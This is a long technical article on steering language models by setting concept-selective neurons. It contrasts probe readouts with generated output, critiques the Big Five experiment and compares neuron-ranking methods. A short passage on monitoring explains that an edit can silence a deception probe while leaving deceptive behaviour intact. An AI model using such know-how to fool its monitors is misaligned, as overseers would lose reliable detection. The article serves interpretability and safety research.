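# Steering language models through concept-selective neurons: why control of internal representations may not reach the generated output

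## Neurons, probes and outputs: what is being compared

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce each word, it computes many intermediate numbers, which mechanistic interpretability researchers study to find out how the network arrives at its output. Some of these numbers track recognisable concepts. For example, one tends to be high when the text is about cooking, and another when it is in French. Researchers can therefore pick out the units whose values track a concept, force those values up or down while the model runs, and check whether the model behaves as though the text were about something else.

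Researchers can judge whether steering worked by reading the generated text or by using a probe, a small classifier that infers the concept from the model's internal state. The probe's prediction often switches to the new concept while the generated text hardly changes.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

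Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

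$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route by which layers pass information to one another. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. One can therefore examine each component's contribution separately, and that contribution stays in the stream unless a later component adds its opposite.

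The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, follows the usual practice of omitting it, because for a given input it roughly multiplies everything by one number. The simplification is mostly harmless, but an edit that makes the vector much longer will also shrink the relative share of everything else in it.

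### What one neuron adds

The MLP block has a hidden layer that is usually several times wider than the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of that layer, and its activation is a single number at each token position.

Many recent open models compute this number with a gate, a design that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, worked out in several versions. (He found that they improved the model and offered no explanation of why.) The Llama models use the version called SwiGLU. In it, neuron $j$ has two weight vectors on its input side, a gate vector $g_j$ and an input vector $u_j$, and its activation is

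$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the rescaled residual vector. Each dot product measures how strongly $x$ points along a given direction. Swish lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly nothing, so the gate decides whether the neuron is active and the other dot product supplies a size and a sign. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the other is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the other is −2, the activation is about −5.7.

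The neuron also has a third vector, on its output side: the write vector $w_j$. The whole block then comes down to a weighted sum, which Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, set out as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

Training fixes the write vectors, so only the activations vary from text to text. Each token receives a different mixture of the same vectors. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a 12-layer version of GPT-2 with 3,072 neurons in each layer, which makes about 36,000 write vectors, each 768 numbers long.

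If a researcher intervenes on a neuron by replacing $a_j$ with another value $a_j^*$, the formula shows that the block's output changes by $(a_j^* - a_j)\,w_j$. The researcher chooses the size of this change, but training set its direction, $w_j$, which may have little to do with the concept for which the neuron was selected.

A gated activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its write vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A low activation therefore doesn't mean that the neuron is inactive. Researchers also differ in which value they record. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, a study of how models handle the Big Five personality traits, Harada and Hamada (2026) characterise a neuron by its value before the nonlinear function. In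 a gated block, the gate's dot product can be high while the activation is near zero or negative.

### From the last vector to a word

After the final layer, the model uses the residual vector at the last token position to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $e_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score for each token, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

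$$z_v = e_v \cdot h_L, \qquad p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Suppose a prompt asks for the topic of a sentence and only three answers are possible: "sport", with a logit of 2, "cooking", with 1, and "finance", with 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If an intervention raises the logit of "cooking" by half a point, its probability rises to 35 per cent, but "sport" is still the most likely at 57 per cent. A program that always picks the most likely token will therefore output the same word as before. Raising all three logits by the same amount would not change the probabilities at all, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

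Geva and colleagues use this arithmetic to work out what a single neuron contributes to a single token. Leaving normalisation aside again, the neuron adds $a_j\,(e_v \cdot w_j)$ to the logit of token $v$, which multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by the exponential of that amount. The factor $e_v \cdot w_j$ depends only on the model's weights, so one can calculate it without running any text. If it is about equal for "sport" and "cooking", no activation, however extreme, will much change the relative probability of the two words by this route.

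A neuron also affects the output indirectly, because every layer above it takes the altered residual vector as input and may add something different as a result. Unlike the direct contribution, which can be written in one line of algebra, the indirect one can only be found by running the model. For a neuron in the middle of the network, it can be most of the neuron's effect.

### The linear probe

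The classifier that researchers use to look inside is normally a linear probe. To build one, they collect texts with known labels, run each through the model, and save the residual vector from some layer $\ell$. Then they fit a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

gives the right label as often as possible. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. The label or score that the fitted probe gives for an internal state is the probe readout.

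The probe has the same mathematical form as the model's output step, a matrix times a vector followed by a softmax. But the unembedding matrix is part of the model, and its result determines the next token. The probe's matrix is trained separately on a different task, usually using representations from an earlier layer. No layer takes the probe's result as input, so removing the probe doesn't change the generated text. There is also no general reason for the probe's row for "cooking" to point in the same direction as the unembedding row for the word "cooking". Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this disconnect a main limitation of the method. A probe can show that a representation correlates with a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions.

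Researchers tend to prefer linear probes because a more flexible classifier might learn to compute the answer itself from partial evidence, or memorise the training set. A common check, which Belinkov credits to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it is also accurate on those, its accuracy on the real labels is only weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

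Even a linear probe can track something other than its intended target. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot-control models, gives the example of a probe for the height of whatever object an instruction names. If every training instruction named the red mug, the probe could score perfectly by tracking the red mug's height and ignoring the instruction. The paper uses "weak decodability" to mean that a probe works on data like its training data. Strong decodability requires the same probe, without retraining, to stay accurate when someone changes the relevant input, for instance by asking for the blue bowl.

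### Readable, used, controllable

A working wall thermometer is normally a good guide to a room's temperature, but it doesn't heat the room. Warming its bulb with a hand raises the reading and leaves the room as cold as it was.

People conflate three claims about a concept in a model. A concept is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the model's activations on texts the probe wasn't trained on. It is *used* if the model's later computation depends on that information, so that the output would be different without it. It is *controllable* if setting it to a chosen value produces output that matches that value.

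A probe's test accuracy shows only that a concept can be decoded, and careful recent work such as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) typically makes no causal claim from it. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, for example, researchers remove the component of the residual vector along the probe's direction and test whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, that is evidence of use, provided the removal did not damage other information as well. If it doesn't, Barez and colleagues warn, one can't conclude that the information went unused, because the model may hold a second copy or have another way of reaching the same result.

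An intervention controls a model only if it changes the output in the intended way. If the activations for a sentence about sport are pushed towards "cooking", the model may answer "finance" or produce nonsense, which shows that something downstream clearly depends on the activations but does not show control. Bhardwaj and colleagues define steerability strictly. The activation is shifted until the probe gives the value that a different input would have produced, and the model's behaviour is then compared with its behaviour on that different input. For the sport sentence, the standard would be the model's response to a real sentence about cooking. Many studies use a weaker standard, but this one makes the right comparison because it treats the change in the probe's value as the starting point of the test and judges success by the output.

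These claims don't imply one another. A representation can hold information that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues also stress that finding a mechanism and confirming by experiment that it matters does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour. Even successful control is weaker evidence than it looks, because an intervention may produce the desired behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

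Much work in this area assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that the phrase covers separate claims, among them that a linear probe can measure a concept and that adding a steering vector (a fixed vector added to the residual stream to shift the output in a chosen direction) can modify it. Earlier theoretical work by Park and colleagues connected reading to control by showing that, with a suitable choice of geometry, these claims coincide. But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof applies only to the last layer, immediately before the unembedding, so it does not cover edits to neurons in the middle of the network.

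*Representational control* is the ability of an intervention to move the probe readout to a chosen concept. *Output control* is the ability of the same kind of intervention to move what the model generates to that concept. Harada and Hamada make the same distinction but call output control "behavioral control".

### Monitoring and correcting models

The distinction matters in practice because developers want to use these tools for safety, and some already do. Google DeepMind has put probes for detecting attempted cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini, drawing on work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Probes are attractive because they add very little to the cost of running the model, which computes its activations anyway. Having a second language model check every conversation could double that cost. Wide adoption is still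 some way off. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists obstacles including accuracy, since legitimate security work and attacks can look much alike, and the overhead of checking every token.

For this kind of monitoring, the concept only needs to be readable. A probe that reliably flags requests for malware is useful whether or not the model uses the direction the probe found.

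Correction is different because it requires control over the output. Barez and colleagues survey proposed methods, including steering vectors that make a model less inclined to flatter its users, edits that replace a stored fact, and techniques that remove dangerous knowledge by rewriting the write vectors. Setting neurons to chosen values is a similar method. Suppose a developer suppresses the neurons associated with deception, then checks the correction with a probe for deception, and the probe stops firing. The model may have become more honest, or the edit may have changed the probe's reading and little else. In the second case, the developer has disabled the monitor without correcting the behaviour.

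## The Big Five experiment: a strong shift in the probe, a weaker shift in the label

In April 2026, Harada and Hamada, of the Japanese company Araya, published an experiment in which they set concept-selective neurons in a language model to extreme values and recorded both the probe readout and the label that the model generated. Their concepts were the Big Five, a widely used set of personality domains: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness. For some domains, the edits moved the probe readout to the chosen domain in more than 80 per cent of trials, but they moved the label in about half of trials at best. These figures come from edits of very different sizes, and correcting for that makes the gap larger.

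### Sixty statements, five labels

The inputs are the 60 statements of the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire on which people rate their own personality. Each domain has 12 statements, half of which describe the low end of the trait, so "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be quiet" both belong to Extraversion. An edit towards Extraversion succeeds if the model classifies a statement from another domain, such as "Worries a lot", as about Extraversion. The experiment doesn't test whether the edit makes the model more outgoing.

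Harada and Hamada put every statement into the same prompt, which instructs the model to act as a classifier, lists the five domain names, and asks for exactly one of them with no other text. The list is repeated at the end, after the statement. They read the residual vector at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. So the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give, along with the meaning of the statement.

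The main model in the experiment is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 with 32 layers. The probing also covered three other models of about 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and three smaller ones of 2 to 3 billion. The neuron maps and the edits cover only Llama 3.

### Readable after a fifth of the network

The 60 statements were too few to set some aside for testing, so Harada and Hamada trained each probe on 59 statements, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every statement had been left out once. They did this at every layer and averaged the results. Chance accuracy was about 20 per cent.

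In all the models, probe accuracy rises steeply through the early layers, levels off about a fifth of the way up (around layer 6 in Llama 3), and stays high to the final layer. The curves are nearly the same for the smaller and larger models. In two-dimensional maps of the residual vectors, the five domains look increasingly mixed in the deeper layers, but this has little effect on probe accuracy. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a direction that a linear classifier can still detect.

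Some earlier studies found that information about personas became clearest in deeper layers. Harada and Hamada suggest that their results differ because their probes track what a statement is about, while the earlier work looked at the personality a model shows in its own replies, which may depend more on late layers. That is plausible, but it can't account for the gap between the probe and label results in their own experiment, because both tests measure recognition of a statement's domain.

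### Which neurons count as selective

To find the neurons, Harada and Hamada record each neuron's value before the nonlinear function, at the last token of each of the 60 statements. For each domain, they then rank the neurons by average precision (AP), which is high if ordering the statements by a neuron's value puts that domain's statements first.

They use three different cut-offs on these rankings. To map where selective neurons sit, they take the top 1,000 for each domain. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 14,336 neurons in each of the 8-billion-parameter model's 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, so each domain's top 1,000 makes up about 0.2 per cent of them. These neurons cluster in layers 6 to 11 and again in layers 16 to 19. Neurons selective for Agreeableness are common in the earliest layers, while those for Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness are scarce there and become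 more frequent from the middle onwards. Harada and Hamada connect the early Agreeableness neurons with instruction tuning, the training stage that rewards cooperative answers. But they studied only instruction-tuned models, and testing this explanation would require examining the same model before that stage.

The paper measures the overlap between domains using the top 10 per cent of neurons for each. It divides the number of neurons that two domains share by the number that belong to either. Two random sets would score about 0.05, and every pair of domains falls far below that. Extraversion shares more neurons with the others than most domains do. Agreeableness and Conscientiousness tend to go together in human personality data, but their neuron sets overlap relatively little. The paper acknowledges that some of the separation comes from the method, because the ranking looks for neurons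 that distinguish one domain from the other four, not for shared ones.

The edits use the top 30 per cent of neurons, a much broader group than either of the others. The finding of small, separate clusters may not hold for this group, because a neuron at the 30 per cent mark may be only slightly more responsive to its domain than an average one.

The experiment used the same 60 statements to choose the neurons, set their new values and test the edits, so both success rates could well be lower on new statements. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this kind of selectivity as the distance between a neuron's typical values on concept texts and on other texts, in units of the spread. It fell from about 6 on the texts used for selection to about 2 on new texts, and for several concepts it dropped below the level of made-up control concepts.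 Reuse affects the probe and label tests alike, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

### Boosting, suppression and two rates

Boosting replaces the activations of neurons selective for the target domain with their 99th percentile on that domain's statements. There are only 12 of these, so the new value is practically the highest of the twelve. Suppression works on the neurons selective for the domain that the researchers want to remove. It sets them to their 1st percentile on statements from outside that domain, which is close to the lowest of 48 values. (Another passage in the paper has both percentiles computed over all 60 statements, so the exact values are uncertain.)

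Harada and Hamada then sort the outcomes with two rates. The targeted success rate, or TSR, is the share of trials in which the predicted label is the one the edit aimed at. Spillover is the share in which the prediction changes to a label that is neither the true one nor the target. If $y_i$ is the true label of trial $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction after the edit, $c^+$ the target and $N$ the number of trials, then

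$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = c^+], \qquad \mathrm{Spillover} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \neq c^+]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a researcher pushes 40 statements from other domains towards Extraversion. If 20 of them end up as Extraversion, 8 as some other wrong domain and 12 keep their true label, the TSR is 0.5 and the spillover is 0.2.

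Neither formula includes the model's prediction before the edit. This isn't a problem for the probe test, because Harada and Hamada kept only statements that the probe had classified correctly before the edit, so any wrong label afterwards must come from the edit. They don't report such a filter for the label test, or the model's accuracy on the labelling task without an edit. If the model already answered "Extraversion" to some statements about Agreeableness, those statements could count as successes when Extraversion was the target and as spillover when the target was, say, Conscientiousness.

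### The probe follows

For the probe test, Harada and Hamada edited layer 16, where probe accuracy was highest, and changed the top 30 per cent of that layer's neurons (about 4,300) for each domain.

Boosting alone raised the TSR and caused almost no spillover. Suppression alone mostly caused spillover, with a TSR around a quarter of the spillover rate. If each statement that lost its true label moved at random to one of the other four, one would land on the target for every three that landed elsewhere, making the TSR a third of the spillover rate. The observed ratio is close to that, so suppression seems to remove the original concept without pulling the probe towards any particular replacement.

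Combining suppression and boosting gave the largest shifts, with a TSR above 0.8 for some domains and little spillover. Suppression lowered the true domain's score, boosting raised the target domain's score, and the two effects looked roughly additive. Harada and Hamada take this as evidence that MLP neurons have considerable influence on the residual stream. They also see a possible weakness in the method, since a readout that is so easy to move may not reliably predict what the model will do.

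### The label follows less often

In the label test, the edit covers the top 30 per cent of neurons across the whole model. Harada and Hamada apply it only at the first generation step, which is enough because they score the answer as a single token. They compare the probabilities of the tokens for the five domain names and check whether the target's probability is the highest.

Extraversion was the easiest domain to induce, with the highest TSR, at roughly 50 per cent, and fairly little spillover. Edits towards Agreeableness and Negative Emotionality often produced the intended label, but they produced an unintended one about as often, and in many of those cases it was Extraversion. Conscientiousness and Open-Mindedness barely responded by comparison.

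So the edits do affect the output, and for Extraversion the effect is large, but they don't work reliably across domains. A developer using them could turn many answers into "Extraversion", intentionally or not, but would struggle to get "Conscientiousness". Harada and Hamada suspect that the drift toward Extraversion comes from the neurons it shares with other domains. This is a guess, and it fits somewhat poorly with the finding that even Extraversion's overlaps are smaller than expected by chance.

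A shorter Japanese version by the same two researchers, *大規模言語モデルにおける性格概念の表現位置と操作可能性* (原田 and 濱田, 2026), came out a month earlier. It describes a label test that edits the top 10 per cent of the model's neurons, or about 46,000. The pattern is much the same, with Extraversion easy to induce, Agreeableness and Negative Emotionality prone to spillover, and weaker effects for the remaining two domains. If both descriptions are accurate, tripling the number of edited neurons did not fix the domains that were hard to control. Neither version gives the exact rates needed to tell whether it helped at all.

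### The two tests use different edits

Summaries of the experiment usually compare a TSR above 0.8 for the probe with roughly 0.5 for the label, but the label test edits 32 times as many neurons (about 137,600 against 4,300). If it also combines boosting with suppression, as the description of the method implies, it edits even more. Two sets, each containing 30 per cent of the model's neurons, would together cover 51 per cent if they overlapped only as much as expected by chance.

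Harada and Hamada mention in a single sentence that they also tried the smaller edit on the label, changing neurons in layer 16 only. The TSR was close to zero. Combining this with the other results gives three of the four figures that a fair comparison needs:

| Neurons edited | Probe readout | Generated label |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of layer 16 (about 4,300) | TSR above 0.8 for some domains | TSR close to zero |
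| Top 30% of the whole model (about 137,600) | Not reported | TSR up to about 0.5 |

The top row is the like-for-like comparison, and it shows a much larger gap than the headline suggests. The same edit redirects the probe in most trials, at least for the more responsive domains, but barely changes the model's answer. The label reached 0.5 only with an edit many times larger. The true gap may be larger still, because the label test had no stated filter for statements the model already got wrong.

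The probe test has another advantage that the table doesn't show. The probe reads the residual stream at the edited layer, while the label depends on everything that the remaining half of the network does with the edited vector. Editing layer 16 and also reading out probes at layers 20, 25 and 32 would have helped distinguish two possible failures. If those probes had also switched to the target, the information would have survived to the end without affecting the answer. If they had drifted back to the true domain, the edit would have faded on the way. The published results fit either explanation.

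Edits to a single layer may still work, despite the TSR near zero at layer 16. Harada and Hamada picked this layer because the probe was most accurate there, but probe accuracy may be a poor guide to where an edit most influences the output. Wu and colleagues measured how much a steering direction changes the probabilities of output tokens, and found that the effect depended sharply on the layer and peaked late. When they used held-out data to select the layer in a series of Qwen models, the best one was always about 80 per cent of the way up, which would be around layer 26 in a 32-layer model. They added a vector to the residual stream instead of setting individual neurons, so the best depth might differ for the Big Five neurons, for which nobody has run the layer-by-layer comparison.

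The whole-model edit may not be the best attempt at changing the label either, even though it is the largest. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026), editing neurons in all 36 layers of a model at once lowered its accuracy from 31.56 to 29.41 per cent, while editing only the 21 layers that had helped on validation data raised it to 32.92 per cent. The task was different, but edits in some layers might also counteract edits in others when the target is a personality label. A better choice of layers could then push the label's TSR above 0.5 and narrow the gap between the best probe result and the best label result. It wouldn't change the comparison in the top row of the table.

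### What is missing

The most important omission is a matched random control, which would apply the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons spread over the same layers. Setting a third of a network's neurons to extreme values is so drastic that some labels would probably change whichever neurons were picked. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucination in medical language models, found that editing the selected neurons affected the models' answers, but that editing random neurons affected them about as much. The estimated advantage of the selected neurons was only 0.0042, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096.

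The missing control matters most for Extraversion, the Big Five domain with the best result. Edits aimed at other domains often ended in Extraversion, so a random edit might do the same. If so, part of Extraversion's 50 per cent would come from disturbing the network rather than from the choice of neurons. This is less of a concern for Conscientiousness and Open-Mindedness, whose TSRs are already so low that a control could hardly make them look weaker.

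Harada and Hamada only asked the model to choose among five names, and they list longer, free generation as future work. The modest control they found was therefore over a classification. It offers no direct evidence on whether the same edits would change how a model writes a letter or handles an argument.

The paper also doesn't report exact rates. It presents the results in charts, and the text gives only approximate figures such as "exceeding 0.8" and "close to zero", with no table of TSR and spillover by domain and no confidence intervals. At most 48 statements are available for each target, because the other 12 already belong to it. With 48 independent trials, an observed rate of 0.5 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.36 to 0.64, and a rate of 0.8 has one of about 0.69 to 0.91. Chance could easily explain small differences between domains, but the gap between probe and label is too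 wide for that, particularly in the like-for-like comparison.

### An explanation without a test

Harada and Hamada attribute the weak effect on labels to the network's robustness. They argue that the model spreads its processing over many components, and that those outside the edit can "counteract or dilute" the intended change. This could be right, but the experiment does not test it, because they measured the label after the edit without recording how the attention blocks or the unedited neurons responded.

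The two verbs also describe different mechanisms. Dilution means that the unedited components contribute the same amount as before, and the edit is too small a part of the total to change which label the model outputs. In counteraction, later components respond to the edit by changing their own contributions in the opposite direction. Comparing what each later component adds to the residual stream with and without the edit would distinguish the two.

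A third possibility is that the edited neurons' write vectors shift the probe's output but hardly affect the choice between the five label tokens. This would not require the rest of the network to counteract the edit.

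## How concept-selective neurons are chosen, and what the ranking leaves out

Harada and Hamada chose their Big Five neurons by average precision (AP), a score that depends only on a neuron's activations and the concept labels. It includes neither the neuron's write vector nor any measurement of the output, so a neuron can get a perfect score even if changing it would leave the model's answer unchanged.

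### Average precision, step by step

Suppose a researcher has ten sentences, three of them about cooking, and wants to know how selective a neuron is for cooking. She runs the sentences through the model, records the neuron's activation on each, and sorts them from highest to lowest. The cooking sentences come out at ranks 1, 2 and 5. At each of those ranks she works out the precision, meaning the share of sentences so far that are about cooking. This gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and AP is their average:

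$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{5}\right) \approx 0.87$$

In general, if $P$ inputs are about the concept and the $k$-th of them stands at rank $r_k$, then

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

The score is 1 only if all the concept's inputs come first.

AP depends only on the order of a neuron's activations, so it doesn't measure the size of the response. A neuron with an activation of 0.11 on every cooking sentence and 0.10 on everything else scores 1, as does a neuron with activations of 8 and 0. But raising the first neuron from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.01 times its write vector to the residual stream, while raising the second from 0 to 8 adds 8 times its write vector.

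AP also rewards only high activations. If the three cooking sentences had the lowest activations, at ranks 8, 9 and 10, the neuron would separate them perfectly from the rest but score only 0.22. Neurons that respond to a concept with unusually low values therefore rank at the bottom of the list.

### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, at Apple, introduced the method in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020). They treated every unit in a language model as a classifier and called the units that best detected a concept its "expert units". They collected 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and 100 to 1,000 that didn't, and took a unit's highest value in a sentence as its response. Harada and Hamada instead take the value at the last token.

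For most of these concepts, the positive sentences shared a keyword used in one dictionary sense and the negative sentences lacked the word, so a unit could score well just by responding to the word. The other 297 concepts were harder because both groups contained the same word with different meanings, such as "note" for a reminder and for a musical tone. In GPT-2 Large, at least one unit passed a very strict AP threshold for 15 per cent of the easier concepts but only 3 per cent of the harder ones, even though the threshold for the harder ones was slightly lower. Many units that seem selective for a meaning may therefore be responding to the word itself.

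Why should a unit that detects a concept also help to produce it? Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, start from the fact that a language model continues its own text. If the text so far is about football, words about football become more likely, so the model has to register the topic in order to stay on it. They write this as

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$$

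where $x$ is a text and $c$ a concept. The second factor on the right is how plausible the text is as language, and the first is how strongly it shows the concept. Their hypothesis is that the model already contains the first factor and that the expert units contribute to it. They did get GPT-2 to write about chosen topics by forcing these units to their typical values.

This argument is reasonable for topics in running text, but it applies less well to the Big Five experiment. There, the model has to name the domain that "Worries a lot" belongs to, rather than continue a text about worrying. Neurons that respond to the statement may not help choose the name.

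The two projects also differ in how far down the ranking they go. Out of about 221,000 units in RoBERTa Large, Suau and colleagues found a median of 7 per concept with an AP of at least 0.95. Harada and Hamada set no minimum AP and edit the top 30 per cent of neurons.

### What sixty statements can support

A neuron that has nothing to do with a concept still gets an AP above zero, because some of the concept's inputs will land near the top by luck. If every order is equally likely, the average score is

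$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AP}] = \frac{1}{N}\left[H_N + (N - H_N)\,\frac{P-1}{N-1}\right], \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs. For three cooking sentences among ten, this gives 0.45, so the neuron's 0.87 is less impressive than it looks. For 12 statements among 60, as in the Big Five data, it gives 0.25. People often use the share of positives, here 0.20, as the chance level, but that is accurate only for large datasets. In a small one, a single lucky hit at rank 1 raises the average noticeably.

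Chance is a bigger problem when so many neurons are ranked. A random order puts five of a domain's 12 statements in the first five places about once in 6,900 tries. Llama 3 has 458,752 neurons, so about 67 of them would show this pattern even if none responded to the domain. If the other seven statements are spread evenly over the remaining places, such a neuron has an AP of about 0.6. The top neurons are probably not flukes, since chance almost never produces a score near 1. Further down the list, real and accidental selectivity become hard to tell apart.

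The 30 per cent cut-off must let in many neurons of this kind, because a ranking always has a top 30 per cent, even if no neuron responds to the concept. In that case, the cut-off would be only slightly above 0.25. The sets for the five domains also add up to 150 per cent of the network, so a neuron belongs to 1.5 sets on average.

A quick check would be to shuffle the 60 labels, rank the neurons again and look at the resulting scores. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, ran this kind of test on a small coding model, looking for neurons that respond to parts of the Python language such as the `for` loop. For all 31 constructs he tested, the real response was at least seven times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. He also found that a median of 56 prompts was enough for the pattern across all neurons to nearly match the one from the full set of 720. Python constructs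 differ from personality traits, but 12 statements per domain seems few by comparison.

### Adding the size of the response

The simplest alternative to AP is the difference between a neuron's mean activation on the concept's inputs and its mean on the others. This accounts for size, but it favours neurons whose activations are large and variable on any text. Cohen's d corrects for that by dividing by the neuron's spread $s$ within the two groups:

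$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

If a neuron averages 5 on cooking sentences and 3 on others, with a spread of 4, the mean difference is 2 and $d$ is 0.5. Wilam's score is similar but takes the spread from ordinary code, measured separately for different kinds of token and position. When he measured the spread more coarsely, the list of top neurons usually changed more than when he redrew the prompts.

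These scores are still calculated without using the output, but neurons that score highly can matter to it. Wilam set the top 5 per cent of neurons for each construct to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token where Python's grammar determines it. By the end of training, zeroing these neurons worsened predictions more than zeroing random sets of the same size for 14 of 16 constructs.

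In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) compared several scores for choosing neurons in three models that name the emotion in a voice recording. They selected 0.5 per cent of the neurons for each emotion. One score was the gap between how often a neuron was active for that emotion and how often it was active on average. Switching off the neurons with the largest gaps cut accuracy on the emotion by 13 to 15 percentage points and changed accuracy on the others by less than 2 on average. Neurons chosen for being active often were not specific to one emotion. In one model, switching them off cut accuracy on every emotion by about 35 points.

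Amplifying the neurons with the largest gaps raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 points, even though the model clearly used these neurons. The small gain may be partly due to the test, because amplification can only help on recordings that the model would otherwise get wrong.

### Adding the effect on the output

Attribution scores bring in the output itself. The researcher picks a number that summarises the model's choice, such as the logit of "cooking" minus the logit of "sport". Call it $m$. The score of a neuron is then

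$$(a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are its activations on two contrasting inputs and the gradient $\partial m/\partial a$ is the change in $m$ per unit of activation. A neuron needs both factors to score highly. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this score to find the neurons behind particular tasks, and notes that many neurons may respond differently to two nouns without affecting which verb the model chooses.

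A simpler version replaces the gradient with the neuron's direct contribution to the logits. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which numbers models prefer when any answer is acceptable, multiplies the change in activation by the projection of the write vector onto the difference between unembedding rows. This score would detect the problem raised at the end of the Big Five experiment, that the write vectors might hardly affect the choice between labels. It doesn't measure effects that pass through later layers, and the study also uses a gradient score for candidate neurons with such effects.

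Attribution has its own weaknesses. The gradient describes the effect of a small change around the current activation, but boosting a neuron to its 99th percentile can be a large change, and the slope may be quite different at the higher value. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) warns that gradient-based scores can be unreliable approximations of causal effects. The choice of score can also change the conclusion. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models by zeroing the top-ranked ones. They could reliably locate only the Chinese neurons with a gradient-based score, but the asymmetry between the two languages reversed when they used a different attribution. Only the more modest claim that most models have some language-specific neurons held under both.

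### Encoded and used information

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested whether a neuron ranking that works well for probes also works well for interventions. They studied grammatical features such as tense, number and gender, mainly in multilingual BERT, which represents each word at each layer by 768 numbers. They call each number a neuron, although these numbers are coordinates of the vector passed between layers, not MLP neurons.

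Three methods of ranking neurons were compared. Linear trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the size of their weights in it. Gaussian fits a classifier that assumes neuron values follow bell-shaped distributions, and at each step adds the neuron that improves the classifier most. Probeless uses no classifier and ranks neurons by how much their average values differ between labels.

The first test measured a probe's accuracy using only the top-ranked coordinates, over 156 combinations of language, feature and layer. The Gaussian ranking gave the best small sets and the Linear ranking gave the best large ones, while Probeless was usually behind both. But the results also depended partly on the probe. In some combinations, the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its best ranking. Antverg and Belinkov attributed this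 largely to memorisation, because the Gaussian classifier was also relatively good at learning random labels.

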